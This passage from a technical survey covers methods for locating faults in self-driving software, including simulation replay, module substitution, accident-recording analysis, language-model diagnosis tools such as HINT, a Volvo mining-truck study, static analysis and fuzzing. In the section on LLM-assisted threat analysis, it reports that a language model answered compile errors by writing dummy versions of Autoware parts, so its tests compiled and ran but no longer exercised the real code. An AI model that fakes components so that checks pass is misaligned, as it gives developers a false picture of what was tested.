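DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned trajectories (97%), while repeating the whole drive did so for fewer than 1% on average. DeFT also reproduced the faulty trajectory for all 658 collisions every time, and it cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on the test generator. These savings exclude the roughly 13 to 45 seconds per drive needed to build the tests, which developers do only once.

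A developer can also record the planner's inputs from inside its code. When the researchers tried this, it added about 50 milliseconds to a calculation that normally takes 220. Such a delay could change the timing the developer wants to study.

The team also ran scenarios from Autoware's official test suite on version 0.45.0. The planned trajectories again varied between drives, but DeFT reproduced at least three quarters of them almost exactly. Many of these scenarios required little more than driving straight ahead, and the paper reports no reproduced collisions for Autoware.

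DeFT is better at reproducing a failure than at explaining it. It treats planning as faulty if the planned trajectory leads to the collision, but the planner may have chosen that trajectory because of a wrong prediction. A passing test shows only that the planner no longer chooses the old trajectory. The new trajectory could lead to a different collision, so developers need to simulate the whole drive after a repair.

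### A small research field

Until recently, few researchers worked on debugging self-driving systems. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025 and got 6,641 results. They checked the 2,000 most relevant by hand and found only 15 original studies that fitted their criteria, five of them from 2024. Two of the 15 were the bug studies by Garcia and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The other 13 were about how to find, explain or repair a fault.

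The exact number depends on the selection rules. Shaw and colleagues left out work they considered testing rather than debugging, as well as general research on explaining AI decisions. Their list also lacks a study of perception failures from a conference in the last week of February 2025. Still, there are far more papers on testing. Wan and colleagues cite a survey that found more than 30 papers on testing self-driving systems in leading venues within four years.

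### Replacing modules with perfect ones

Wan and colleagues find the responsible module by asking what would have happened if a module had made no mistakes. A simulator can answer this for most modules because it already knows where every object is and how it will move. It can therefore supply perfect perception, prediction and localization. To imitate perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory. Nobody has a perfect planner, so the tool checks planning by elimination:

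1. It repeats the failed drive with perfect substitutes for all the other modules. If the failure still occurs, planning is responsible.
2. Otherwise, it substitutes one module at a time until the failure disappears. It blames the module that it has just substituted.
3. It then looks for the output that mattered. For planning, this is the first trajectory that breaks a driving rule. For other modules, it is the last output that could still have prevented the failure if it had been correct.

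The tool finds that last output by repeatedly halving the part of the drive it has to search, so 1,000 possible moments require only about 10 repeats. It matches moments by the car's position, speed and acceleration because no two drives have exactly the same timing.

The researchers tested the tool on eight real bugs in Apollo 7.0, and it identified the right module and output every time. But seven of the bugs were in planning, so a tool that always selected planning would have identified the right module in seven cases. Tests with artificial faults provide better evidence because they covered five modules, and the tool always identified the right one. However, only one of these faults was in localization, and the tool identified the wrong output for one of the five control faults.

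The analysis took less than four minutes for the real planning bugs and usually 15 to 20 minutes for faults in other modules. Team members often needed half a day or more to understand a single drive by hand.

The method assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a human taking over, so two independent bugs in the same mile would be extremely unlikely. This argument is weaker for tests that deliberately search for difficult situations. Faults can also make each other worse, as the weak steering and missing speed limit did in Dan's robot experiment.

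Substitution can also point to the wrong module. In the parked van example, a localization error made the van appear to stick out into the lane. A perfect object list would put the van back in its true place on the map and could prevent the needless stop. The published procedure tries perception before localization, so it might attribute the failure to perception. It could also attribute an unavoidable collision to planning.

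### Finding causes in an accident recording

ACAV (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that needs only a recording of the accident. It first removes the parts that probably had nothing to do with the accident, such as driving along an empty road. To find them, it divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and notes the surroundings, the nearby road users and the planner's decisions in each. On average, it removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the relevant ones. Keeping only the last eight seconds would have removed 54% of the frames and kept 83% of the relevant ones.

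ACAV then looks for risky decisions, using rules from California's traffic laws and driver handbook. One rule flags a decision to overtake at an intersection. For each risky moment, ACAV compares the planned motion with the other vehicle's predicted and actual motion. It gets the actual motion from later in the recording.

Suppose the car plans to reach a crossing point in 2 seconds:

| When the stack expects the other car at that point | When the other car is really there | Likely cause |
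|---|---|---|
| After 4 to 5 seconds | After 1.5 to 3 seconds | Wrong prediction |
| After 1.5 to 3 seconds | After 1.5 to 3 seconds | Bad planning |
| After 4 to 5 seconds | After 4 to 5 seconds | The plan was safe, so the car may not have followed it |

ACAV also checks whether the stack wrongly marked the other vehicle as one it could ignore. If the problem is in planning, the tool distinguishes a bad choice of manoeuvre from a bad choice of speed.

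In 103 of 110 simulated Apollo accidents (94%), ACAV found at least one event that may have contributed to the accident. The other seven were minor scrapes. Nobody knew the true causes in advance, so the 94% does not measure accuracy. The researchers replayed the accidents to check the results, but they do not report how many events ACAV identified wrongly.

The tool also found more than one event in most accidents:

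| Event | Accidents |
|---|---|
| The car did not follow the plan, for instance because it skidded | 103 |
| Bad choice of speed | 67 |
| Wrong predicted path | 51 |
| Other vehicle wrongly ignored | 26 |
| Bad choice of manoeuvre | 17 |

Skidding and other loss of control appear in all 103 accidents because the researchers simulated rain or snow every time. A developer still has to decide which of the other events mattered most.

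ACAV's developers tested its accuracy by putting eight artificial faults into Apollo and collecting 1,206 accidents. ACAV identified the cause in 96% of the accidents from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults. It did worse on planning because several related problems often occurred together. Some of the faults were crude. One made Apollo treat every detected vehicle as unimportant, which is probably easier to recognize than a condition that fails only occasionally.

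ACAV has no independent record of where objects were, so a perception error could make its diagnosis wrong. It also depends on what a stack records. When Sun and colleagues tried ACAV on Autoware, it could find wrong paths, wrong speeds and loss of control, but not wrongly ignored vehicles or bad manoeuvres, because Autoware's messages did not include each obstacle's priority or the chosen manoeuvre. Sun and colleagues did not measure ACAV's accuracy on Autoware.

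### Changing the surroundings, then the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for both the object that triggered an accident and the setting that made the stack vulnerable to it. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users.
2. It makes small changes to the surroundings until the accident no longer happens. This identifies the triggering object and provides a similar drive without an accident.
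3. It compares the messages from the two drives. Starting from the control commands, it traces sudden differences back through the stack to the module where they first appeared.
4. It changes that module's settings, in the original surroundings, until the accident no longer happens. The car must behave much as before until just before the accident, so the tool cannot simply keep it parked.

Feng and colleagues used 144 known accidents of 12 types, 128 in Apollo 7.0 and 16 in LAV, a research system that won a driving competition in 2021. ROCAS found a setting that prevented the accident for 10 of the 12 types. Four examples show how the two kinds of change relate:

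| Accident | Change to the surroundings | Change to the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo hits a slow car that it treats as stationary | The other car drives at 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.98 | The speed limit for "stationary" falls from 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Apollo stops behind two cars although it could pass between them | One car moves by 5 centimetres | The safety margin beside obstacles falls from 0.6 to 0.2 metres |
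| LAV stops in a roundabout because it mistakes a red truck for a red light | The truck disappears | The threshold for braking rises from 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LAV stops for a traffic light that applies to another road | The light turns green | The threshold for braking rises from 0.1 to 0.9 |

In the first example, the other car's speed was just below the limit, so either change made Apollo treat it as moving.

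The third step saves a lot of time by narrowing the search to one module. Apollo has 1,114 settings by the researchers' count, but its main modules have between 55 and 222 each. A full analysis took a little over two hours on average, while without the narrower search the tool found no suitable setting in 12 hours.

ROCAS failed on seven accidents of two types. In the first type, other vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or from behind. In the second, LAV had no possible route to its destination and drove into a kerb or roadside plants. Changing a setting did not help because neither system had code to handle these situations.

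As with the weights of the industrial path planner, a new setting can hide a mistake instead of correcting it. In the last row of the table, LAV still looks at the wrong traffic light, and a car that brakes only when its confidence is at least 90% might drive through a real red light. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and the cars completed more of them than before. But the drives closely resembled the accidents the settings were meant to prevent, so the results are weak evidence of how the settings would work in other situations.

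### Tracing errors within perception

Perception consists of many programs, and several of them can contribute to the same failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues developed IRCA, a method for diagnosing such failures, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*. In Autoware's most complex setup, one branch detects objects in the lidar scan with a neural network, another groups nearby lidar points into objects, and a third uses the camera. Later programs merge the results and track the objects.

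IRCA proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the output of each program with the real objects and notes whether the program missed an object, invented one, gave it the wrong class or got its position, size or speed wrong.
2. Where two branches meet, it gives one of them correct data. If the merged result becomes correct, IRCA continues with that branch and drops the other. If the result is still wrong, it does the opposite.
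3. Within the remaining branch, it corrects some of the programs at a time. This separates programs that make errors from those that only pass them on.
4. It reports the responsible programs and the kinds of error they made.

In one real Autoware case, the car did not detect a truck in front of it because both of its detection branches failed. The neural network in one branch missed the truck. The other branch grouped the lidar points wrongly, and a later program in that branch set the size limit for trucks too low. The car would have detected the truck if either branch had worked correctly.

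Wang and colleagues tested IRCA on seven groups of real Autoware faults, all of which caused the car to miss objects. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported programs that were responsible with the share of responsible programs that were reported. IRCA scored 95%, compared with 67% for the method by Wan and colleagues.

The gap between the two tools partly reflects their different purposes. The older method stops when it has found one faulty module, so it misses other programs in a chain. On artificial faults with only one responsible program, the gap was much smaller, 97% versus 91%. IRCA's 95% score also includes answers that cover only one branch, as long as repairing that branch would be enough. In the setup with camera and lidar, its score fell from 97% to 78% when it had to find the faults in every branch.

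IRCA can also show that perception is not responsible. In one simulation, Autoware stopped in front of a ramp, and correcting the object list did not help. The researchers found that the planner also received the unfiltered lidar points, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug.

The researchers also tested IRCA on a real car. The car missed a pedestrian standing next to a parked car and, in another place, a traffic cone. It detected each object after the researchers corrected the output of the programs that IRCA had identified as faulty. IRCA also found all the faulty programs in ten Apollo 9.0 scenarios, four of them with artificial faults. It does not cover failures that occur only when two faults coincide, because the researchers found no such case among the Autoware reports.

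### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | A simulator that can repeat the drive and supply perfect outputs | One module and one output | Several faulty modules, unavoidable collisions |
| Sun and colleagues (ACAV) | A recording with predictions and planning decisions | A list of events that may have caused the accident | Perception errors, missing message fields |
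| Feng and colleagues (ROCAS) | A recording, a simulator and adjustable settings | The triggering object, a module and a setting | Missing functions, bugs that no setting affects |
| Wang and colleagues (IRCA) | The correct list of objects and a way to replace program outputs | Programs within perception and their kinds of error | Faults that cause a failure only in combination |

The methods' accuracy figures cannot be compared directly because each team used different failures and counted success differently, so the choice depends more on the developer's situation. If the failure happened in a simulator, substituting whole modules is a sensible first step because it takes only minutes. If perception is responsible, IRCA can narrow the search further. ROCAS takes longer but is useful when the developer suspects a bad setting.

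A failure on a real road is harder to analyse because nobody has a perfect record of the surroundings. ACAV can start from the car's own recording, but it has to assume that the perception output is correct. ROCAS has a similar problem. If perception never detected a cyclist, the cyclist will be missing from both the recorded object list and the simulated accident. For the tests with the real car, Wang and colleagues had a person on site compare the detected objects with what was actually there. After an accident, someone would have to reconstruct the surroundings from camera images, lidar scans or witness accounts before the tool could identify the faulty program.

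## Tracing a failure to the faulty code

Developers who know which module caused a failure still have a lot of code to search, and a mistake in a single condition can make the car drive badly. ROCAS, the tool by Feng and colleagues, can point to a setting, and ACAV to a risky decision, but neither looks for the faulty lines of code. Shaw and colleagues found that developers still had to locate those lines by hand.

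### A failed overtake in Apollo

In the overtaking bug, Apollo waited behind an almost stationary vehicle although it had room to pass. A developer can work backwards from there:

1. The planned trajectory stays behind the vehicle because the vehicle's predicted path would get in the way of an overtake. Given that prediction, waiting is sensible.
2. The vehicle hardly moves, so the prediction is wrong.
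3. The prediction module lists the vehicle's possible paths and discards some of them before it chooses one. The path on which the vehicle stays in its lane is missing from the remaining paths.
4. A function called FilterLaneSequences discarded it.

Apollo's developers corrected one condition in that function, which Zheng and colleagues print in both versions. In plain words, it reads:

```
Before: discard the path if
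    its distance from the self-driving car is below the limit

After: discard the path if
    its distance from the self-driving car is below the limit
    and it changes to the lane on the left or right
```

Suppose the limit is 10 metres and the prediction module has found three possible paths:

| Path of the other vehicle | Probability | Distance | Old code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
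| Stays in its lane | 90% | 8 m | Discarded | Kept |
| Moves left | 7% | 12 m | Kept | Kept |
| Moves right | 3% | 8 m | Discarded | Discarded |

The old code leaves only the unlikely path, a move to the left into the lane that Apollo needs for overtaking, while the corrected code keeps the most likely path available.

If all three distances were below 10 metres, the old code would leave no path. This fits the title of the pull request, which developers merged on 25 October 2017. The title mentions nearby obstacles without predicted trajectories but not overtaking, so someone who searched the project's history for failed overtakes could easily miss the fix.

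### How HINT finds the module

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues presented HINT, a tool that automates this kind of search. HINT uses a recording of one failed drive, the simulated scenario, Apollo's documentation and the source code, and does not repeat the drive. Ordinary programs process the recording, and language models make most of the judgements.

HINT begins by locating the violation in time. It handles collisions, broken traffic rules and unfinished tasks, such as the failed overtake. For each kind of failure, a program calculates how far the car is from breaking a rule. If the rule requires a distance of at least 2 metres from other vehicles, the margin is:

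margin = measured distance − 2 metres

When the distance shrinks from 3 metres to 2.2 and then to 1.5, the margin falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to −0.5. The violation lasts as long as the margin is negative.

HINT also draws the scene from above, with the lanes and the paths of all vehicles. A language model that can read images then writes a description based on the drawing and the measurements.

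Another language model then proposes modules that could be at fault and tests the most promising one. Each test uses a prepared procedure that specifies which messages to inspect. The test checks whether the module's output follows from its input, explains what later modules did, and makes sense on the map. The model then decides whether the module caused the failure, passed on an earlier error, reacted to one, or merely behaved oddly at the same time.

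Applied to the overtaking bug, the tests could give these results:

| Hypothesis | Evidence in the recording | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Control did not follow the plan | The car moved along the planned trajectory | Rejected |
| Planning was too cautious | The predicted path blocked the overtake | Planning reacted to an earlier error |
| Prediction was wrong | The vehicle hardly moved, although prediction expected it to | Source of the failure |

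HINT drops rejected hypotheses, refines the others, and stops when it has a specific enough answer or no hypotheses left. The result names a module, describes what the module did wrong and lists the evidence.

### Comparing the documents with the code

Much of a module's code is unrelated to a given failure. Apollo chooses different tasks for different driving situations, so the source code alone does not show which ones ran. HINT starts from the points where the module receives messages, follows the calls between functions, and uses configuration files to work out the order of the tasks. It then removes branches that do not fit the recording, which leaves an approximate list of the tasks that ran during the failure.

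For each task, one language model reads only the documents and summarizes what the task should do, while another reads only the code and summarizes what the code does. This keeps a mistake in the code from influencing the description of the intended behaviour.

The model that reads the code also looks up other functions when it needs them. It stops when reading another function would no longer change the summary. Both summaries have the same four parts, shown here for the overtaking bug:

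| Part | Intended behaviour | Behaviour of the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid excessive caution about nearby vehicles | The same |
| Condition for acting | The vehicle is close and the path changes lanes | The vehicle is close |
| Safety requirement | Keep the likely path of a nearby vehicle | Can discard the likely path |
| Assumption about the surroundings | The map shows the vehicle's possible lanes | The same |

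The comparison depends on documents that describe the behaviour in enough detail. Apollo's *Prediction Predictor*, a guide to a later version of the prediction code, explains only that this step ignores less probable paths, and does not mention the distance or the lane change. When the documents omit such details, HINT prompts the language model to infer the intended behaviour from its knowledge of driving and from the failure itself. The code is then compared with the model's guess, which may or may not be right.

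### The suspicion score

HINT takes weak evidence into account when it calculates how suspicious a task is:

S = p0 + (V − p0) × Rg × Rc

- **S** is the suspicion score.
- **p0** is the starting score, 1/N for N candidate tasks. With ten tasks, it is 0.1.
- **V** is the largest mismatch between the two summaries. HINT scores each of the four parts from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score by a fixed weight, which is higher for safety than for assumptions. V is the highest result.
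- **Rg** is the reliability of the intended behaviour. It depends on how well the retrieved documents support the summary, with a deduction for anything the model had to infer.
- **Rc** is the completeness of the code analysis, measured as the share of relevant dependencies that HINT managed to retrieve and analyse.

The score equals V if both kinds of evidence are fully reliable and falls back to p0 if either is worthless. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3.

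The following two cases have ten candidate tasks and the same large mismatch, but different documentation:

| | Good documentation | Poor documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score, p0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mismatch, V | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reliability of the intention, Rg | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Completeness of the code analysis, Rc | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Calculation | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 |
| Score, S | 0.68 | 0.29 |
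| Result | Kept | Discarded |

The formula prevents HINT from identifying a task as faulty with high confidence when a model has only inferred the intended behaviour. But it can also make HINT discard the faulty task because that task is poorly documented.

HINT then divides the score of each remaining task among its functions, according to how directly each contributes to the mismatch. If a task scores 0.68 and its three functions have weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, they receive about 0.41, 0.14 and 0.14. This puts functions at a disadvantage if their task contains many others. If the same task had ten equally relevant functions, each would get only 0.07, while two equally relevant functions in a less suspicious task with a score of 0.40 would get 0.20 each.

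The output is a ranked list of functions and classes (groups of related functions and data), so a developer still has to find the faulty line. Shaw and colleagues also cite an older study by Parnin and Orso, which found that ranked lists of suspicious code do not always speed up repairs.

### How well HINT works

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected faults and nine real bugs in Apollo 9.0. The injected faults included reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. To recreate the real bugs, they put an old version of a function back into the current software. They kept a case only if the correct version passed a simulated drive and the faulty version failed it. This method favours bugs that a developer can reproduce by changing a single function.

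The researchers compared HINT with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. In the full test, both had to start from the failure. In an easier test, the researchers told both which module was faulty.

| Real bugs located, out of 9 | HINT | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting from the failure* | | |
| Faulty class ranked first | 4 | 3 |
| Faulty class among the top five | 7 (77.8%) | 5 (55.6%) |
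| Faulty function among the top ten | 7 | 5 |
| *Given the correct module* | | |
| Faulty class ranked first | 5 | 1 |
| Faulty class among the top five | 8 (88.9%) | 5 (55.6%) |
| Faulty function among the top ten | 8 | 3 |

Claude Code found more faulty functions when it had to identify the module on its own. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the full test gave it a more detailed record of the failure.

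HINT was tested on only nine real bugs, so each one changes the success rate by 11 percentage points. It ranked the correct class in the top five for seven bugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 94%. Two tables in the paper both report this result for the complete system, but one reports that it ranked the correct class first for four bugs and the other for two.

Both tools were also tested on a larger sample of 63 injected faults. Starting from the failure, HINT placed the correct class among its top five for 42 faults and Claude Code did so for 18. Claude Code's count rose to 35 when it also received HINT's diagnostic scripts. When both were given the correct module, Claude Code ranked the correct class first 57% of the time, compared with 46% for HINT. HINT's main advantage on these faults was therefore in tracing the failure to the right module.

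Removing or replacing parts of HINT made it much worse on the real bugs. Without the written description and the drawing of the scene, it identified the correct module for three bugs instead of eight. When the researchers replaced the reconstructed list of tasks with an ordinary map of function calls, HINT placed the correct class among the top five for only two bugs, even with the module known. The search then still included many alternative functions that had not run during the failure.

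HINT found six or seven of the nine faulty classes with each of four language models. Its standard model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released the successors Sonnet 5 and 5.5. Newer models may need less help from HINT's fixed procedure, so the gap between HINT and a general coding agent could be different now.

The benchmark covers only prediction, planning and control. In every case, the failure appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow failures, such as a lidar map that grows until the computer runs out of memory. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible for each failure.

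### Driverless mining trucks

Coding agents can solve many robotics problems when a person has described them well. In *Robo-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original descriptions of 236 issues from 28 public robotics projects. One description, for example, names the command that fails and the type of message that causes the failure. The agents resolved 44% to 57% of the issues, depending on the model and its settings.

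Reports from a mine are often much less specific. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (November 2026) describes a system for investigating failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person filing a report may write only that a truck stopped, and the time they give may be several minutes off. They may also suggest a cause, which can be wrong. The other evidence is a recording of several gigabytes.

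Language models tend to follow such suggestions. The Volvo researchers cite *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which analyzed 48,000 simulated investigations of cloud-computing failures and found that agents rarely abandoned an early theory, even when later evidence contradicted it.

The Volvo system tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. It separates the suspected cause from the observed symptoms.
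2. It finds the last normal moment and the first error in the recording. Conventional programs select unusual signals and events, and a language model turns them into a timeline.
3. Up to five language-model analysts work separately. One builds a tree of possible causes, one looks for alternative explanations, one follows the code, and one checks recent code changes. The fifth tests the reporter's theory, which the others never see.
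4. The system merges matching explanations and ranks them, partly by how many analysts reached the same conclusion.

The researchers tested the system on 12 past incidents, using the code as it was just before each fix. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tools. Both could give three explanations.

| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
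| Faulty module found | 11 | 9 |
| Faulty file found | 10 | 8 |
| Faulty function found | 6 | 4 |
| Faulty file named in the first explanation | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

At these median costs, the group of analysts spent about $93 more on the 12 incidents and found two more files. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but the study does not show that dividing the work produced the improvement. For the same money, Volvo could have run the single agent about nine times on each incident and combined the answers, but the study did not test this. The difference of two incidents could also be due to chance.

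Hiding the reporter's theory from an analyst can help, as one incident shows. A truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter blamed the speed control, and the single agent did the same in all three of its explanations. The bug was in a check that searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, which the truck briefly exceeded. An analyst who had not seen the reporter's theory found the connection.

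The correct answer then ranked third because only one analyst had found it. In another incident, only the analyst who tested the reporter's theory found an explanation that both human experts considered fully correct, so discarding such theories altogether would have been a mistake.

The incident reports, recordings, source code and expert ratings are Volvo's property, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

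### The right code with the wrong explanation

Two Volvo engineers judged the group's explanations against the known fixes. They accepted an explanation if it identified the defect well enough to lead to a repair in the right place, even if some details were wrong. One engineer accepted at least one explanation for nine incidents, and the other for four. They gave the same score to only 31% of the explanations. They did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the study does not show which approach explained failures better.

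The system found at least the correct module in 11 of the 12 incidents. At least one of the two engineers accepted its explanation in eight of those 11, but both accepted it in only three. Neither engineer accepted it in the remaining three incidents, although the system had identified the right file or module. In the twelfth incident, both engineers accepted the explanation even though none of the suggested locations matched the fix. That fix changed 17 files, so matching locations was a poor measure of success.

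Even when a tool finds the faulty function, a wrong explanation of the fault can lead to a bad repair. Suppose a tool correctly identifies FilterLaneSequences but attributes the failure to the 10-metre limit. If a developer lowers the limit to 5 metres, the car in the example overtakes because the other vehicle is 8 metres away, but the failure returns when a vehicle is 4 metres away. Apollo may also become too cautious about neighbouring vehicles 8 metres away, since it no longer discards their possible lane changes.

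A similar problem occurred in a safety test at Volvo. A truck's trailer was tilted while its dump body was up, and a safety check stopped the job. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same dangerous angle. The restart had created a new safety check, which reported a safe angle until its timer ran out. The single agent named the correct function, but it first attributed the failure to the angle limits and left out the restart. Stricter limits would not have stopped the new check from reporting a safe angle after a restart.

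Finding the right code is still useful, because it can save hours of searching. Both engineers thought the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which neither accepted an explanation. But the share of correct files doesn't measure how many failures a system explains correctly. HINT's main results have the same limit, since they measure whether it found the right class or function, with no separate rating of its explanation.

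### Predicting the effects of a fault

Dan hid the code to test more directly whether models could explain a failure. Models received measurements of a faulty simulated robot and a list of possible causes, some of which combined two faults. Anyone who knew what measurements each cause would produce could identify the correct answer.

| Correct diagnoses, out of 94 | Measurements only | With the simulated results of every possible cause |
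|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 89 |

The simulated results made the task easy, since even a program that only compared their text got all 94 right. The models scored low without these results, which suggests that they had trouble predicting how a robot with a particular fault would behave. When Dan asked them to write down their own predictions first, their diagnoses did not improve noticeably.

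The robot with weak steering and a missing speed limit shows how such a prediction can go wrong. In one version of the test, Opus chose its own measurements. It measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it normal, and ruled out the missing limit. But that limit would have slowed the robot only during turns, and another line of code capped its top speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the fault.

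Part of the models' difficulty may be that they were not told a cause could consist of two faults. When Opus chose its own measurements, it identified the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with one fault but only 10 of 50 with two. When it could use the simulator to check what any suspected cause would produce, it solved all 94 tasks.

Developers of driving software could use the same approach by putting each suspected bug into a correct version of the code and comparing the resulting drive with the failure. The Volvo researchers propose something similar as future work. It would be harder than in Dan's experiment because full Apollo drives vary between runs, so a developer would need several for each suspected bug.

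## What static analysis, simulation and road trials add to the bug reports

The repository studies include only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. Other researchers have looked for bugs by scanning the code, driving simulated cars and testing a real one on public roads. If fixed bugs are a good guide to those that remain, these methods should find similar bugs in similar modules.

### Warnings from static analysis

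Static analysis examines code without running it. CodeQL, one such tool, turns source code into a database and searches it for patterns that often indicate a security weakness. In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) prepared 37 searches and ran them on 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim, a Microsoft simulator.

The searches found 12 types of weakness. Integer overflow, in which a number too large for its format wraps around to a small one, made up 59.6% of the findings, and missing or weak checks of incoming data made up 16.1%. The researchers added up the findings from all releases, so a weakness that stayed in five releases counts five times.

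One overflow was in Autoware code that trims a selected part of an image to the image's width:

```
if (roi.x_offset + roi.width > width)
```

If the sum wraps around, the program leaves an oversized selection unchanged. A 32-bit sum wraps around only above about 4 billion, and camera images are only a few thousand pixels wide, so normal driving would not trigger the error, though a corrupted message might.

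An Apollo example is easier to trigger. The code subtracts one lap count from another and checks whether the result is at least 0. The result is an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so a difference below 0 becomes a very large positive number and the check always passes.

The warnings are in very different places from the fixed bugs:

| Part of Apollo | CodeQL findings per release | Fixed bugs in the 2020 study |
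|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 71 | 3 |
| Localization | 19 | 10 |
| Perception | 17 | 30 |
| Planning | At most 10 | 93 |

Cheng and colleagues write that their results resemble those of the 2020 study, but the order of Apollo's modules is almost reversed. CodeQL's standard searches look for low-level mistakes, which are more likely in code that handles raw data from devices. These searches contain no rules about driving, so they could not have found the condition that kept Apollo from overtaking.

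The researchers also conclude that weaknesses usually persist for more than six months. Autoware, for example, had eight C++ warnings and one Python error in each release from August to October 2023, and ten warnings and one error in February 2024. Developers may have overlooked these weaknesses or left them alone because they were harmless.

The share of false alarms is unknown. The researchers reported six problems to the developers, two in Autoware and four in Apollo, and Autoware's developers fixed both of theirs within a month. The researchers had picked problems they were confident were real, so this result is weak evidence about the other warnings.

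### Outside libraries and memory errors

In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Haque, Erfan and colleagues scanned Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core with several other tools. Flawfinder checks C and C++ code, Bandit checks Python, and Semgrep checks both. Semgrep also looks for known vulnerabilities in the outside libraries a project uses.

| Findings | Flawfinder and Bandit | Semgrep, project's own code | Semgrep, outside libraries |
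|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 725 | 71 | 91 |
| openpilot | 1,489 | 57 | 1 |
| Autoware Core | 35 | 7 | 0 |

Apollo uses more than 1,500 libraries, so it has many more chances to include a vulnerable one. A vulnerability in a library also matters only if the stack uses the affected part. The count of zero for Autoware excludes Autoware Universe, which contains many of the driving functions.

For Apollo's own code, Flawfinder and Bandit together gave ten times as many warnings as Semgrep. The number of warnings depends so heavily on the tool that it cannot be used to estimate the number of bugs.

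This matters for memory errors, which caused only 15 of the 499 bugs in the 2020 study. Flawfinder gave 604 warnings for Apollo's C and C++ code alone, many of them about buffers, the blocks of memory that hold data temporarily. Some are probably harmless, because a tool may flag a copying function even if the program only ever copies a 10-character name into a 100-character buffer. Others may be real errors that nobody has triggered yet, which would be missing from the repository studies.

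### Running the suspicious code

Confirming that suspicious code is faulty usually requires running it. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this for Autoware in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 740 places where outside data might influence a safety-relevant decision. For each place, they had two small language models write test programs that feed unusual values into the code, once with details from the static analysis and once without.

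| Stage | Test programs |
|---|---|
| Written | 2,960 |
| Compiled at the first attempt | 701 |
| Compiled after up to three rounds of repair | 1,575 |
| Ran | 652 |
| Crashed | 37 |
| Confirmed a weakness in Autoware | 0 |

Most early failures came from missing or wrongly named files. When the compiler reported a missing part of Autoware, the stronger model often wrote a dummy version of that part. The program then compiled but no longer tested the real code. All 37 crashes were in such dummy code, and most of the programs that ran without crashing had also bypassed Autoware.

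The zero result therefore does not show that the 740 places are safe or that the static analysis was wrong to flag them. The programs also ran for only 60 seconds each instead of the planned 600. Larger models that can search the whole project might do better, as they did in Dan's repair experiment.

The project's static analysis is more informative. It found 2,274 checks on data in Autoware, of which 1,789 test whether a value is within a range. Only 22 test whether data are too old or late, the kind of check that failed in the traffic-light bug. One check can protect several modules, so the small number does not prove that any checks are missing.

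Autoware's own tests have gaps in similar places. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) found working developer-written tests in 8 of 10 modules, but they left out whole files, including a central file of the position filter, as well as code that handles timeouts and unexpected errors. Ordinary test drives rarely run such code either.

### Bugs that DriveFuzz found in simulation

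Fuzzing means running a program many times with automatically varied inputs. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to complete driving systems. The tool starts with a map and a route, then varies the other road users, the weather and slippery patches on the road. A drive fails if the car crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. Otherwise, the tool scores how recklessly the car drove and bases new drives on the most reckless ones.

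The researchers tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. They found 30 new bugs in the two programs and another three in CARLA itself.

| Location of the bug | Autoware | Behavior Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining lidar and camera data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Object detection | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Localization | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 | 17 |
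| Control | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The team attributed 22 bugs to faulty logic, 6 to missing functions and 2 to bad settings. In one Autoware bug, a default setting made the controller aim at a point too far ahead, so the car cut across the kerb in sharp right turns.

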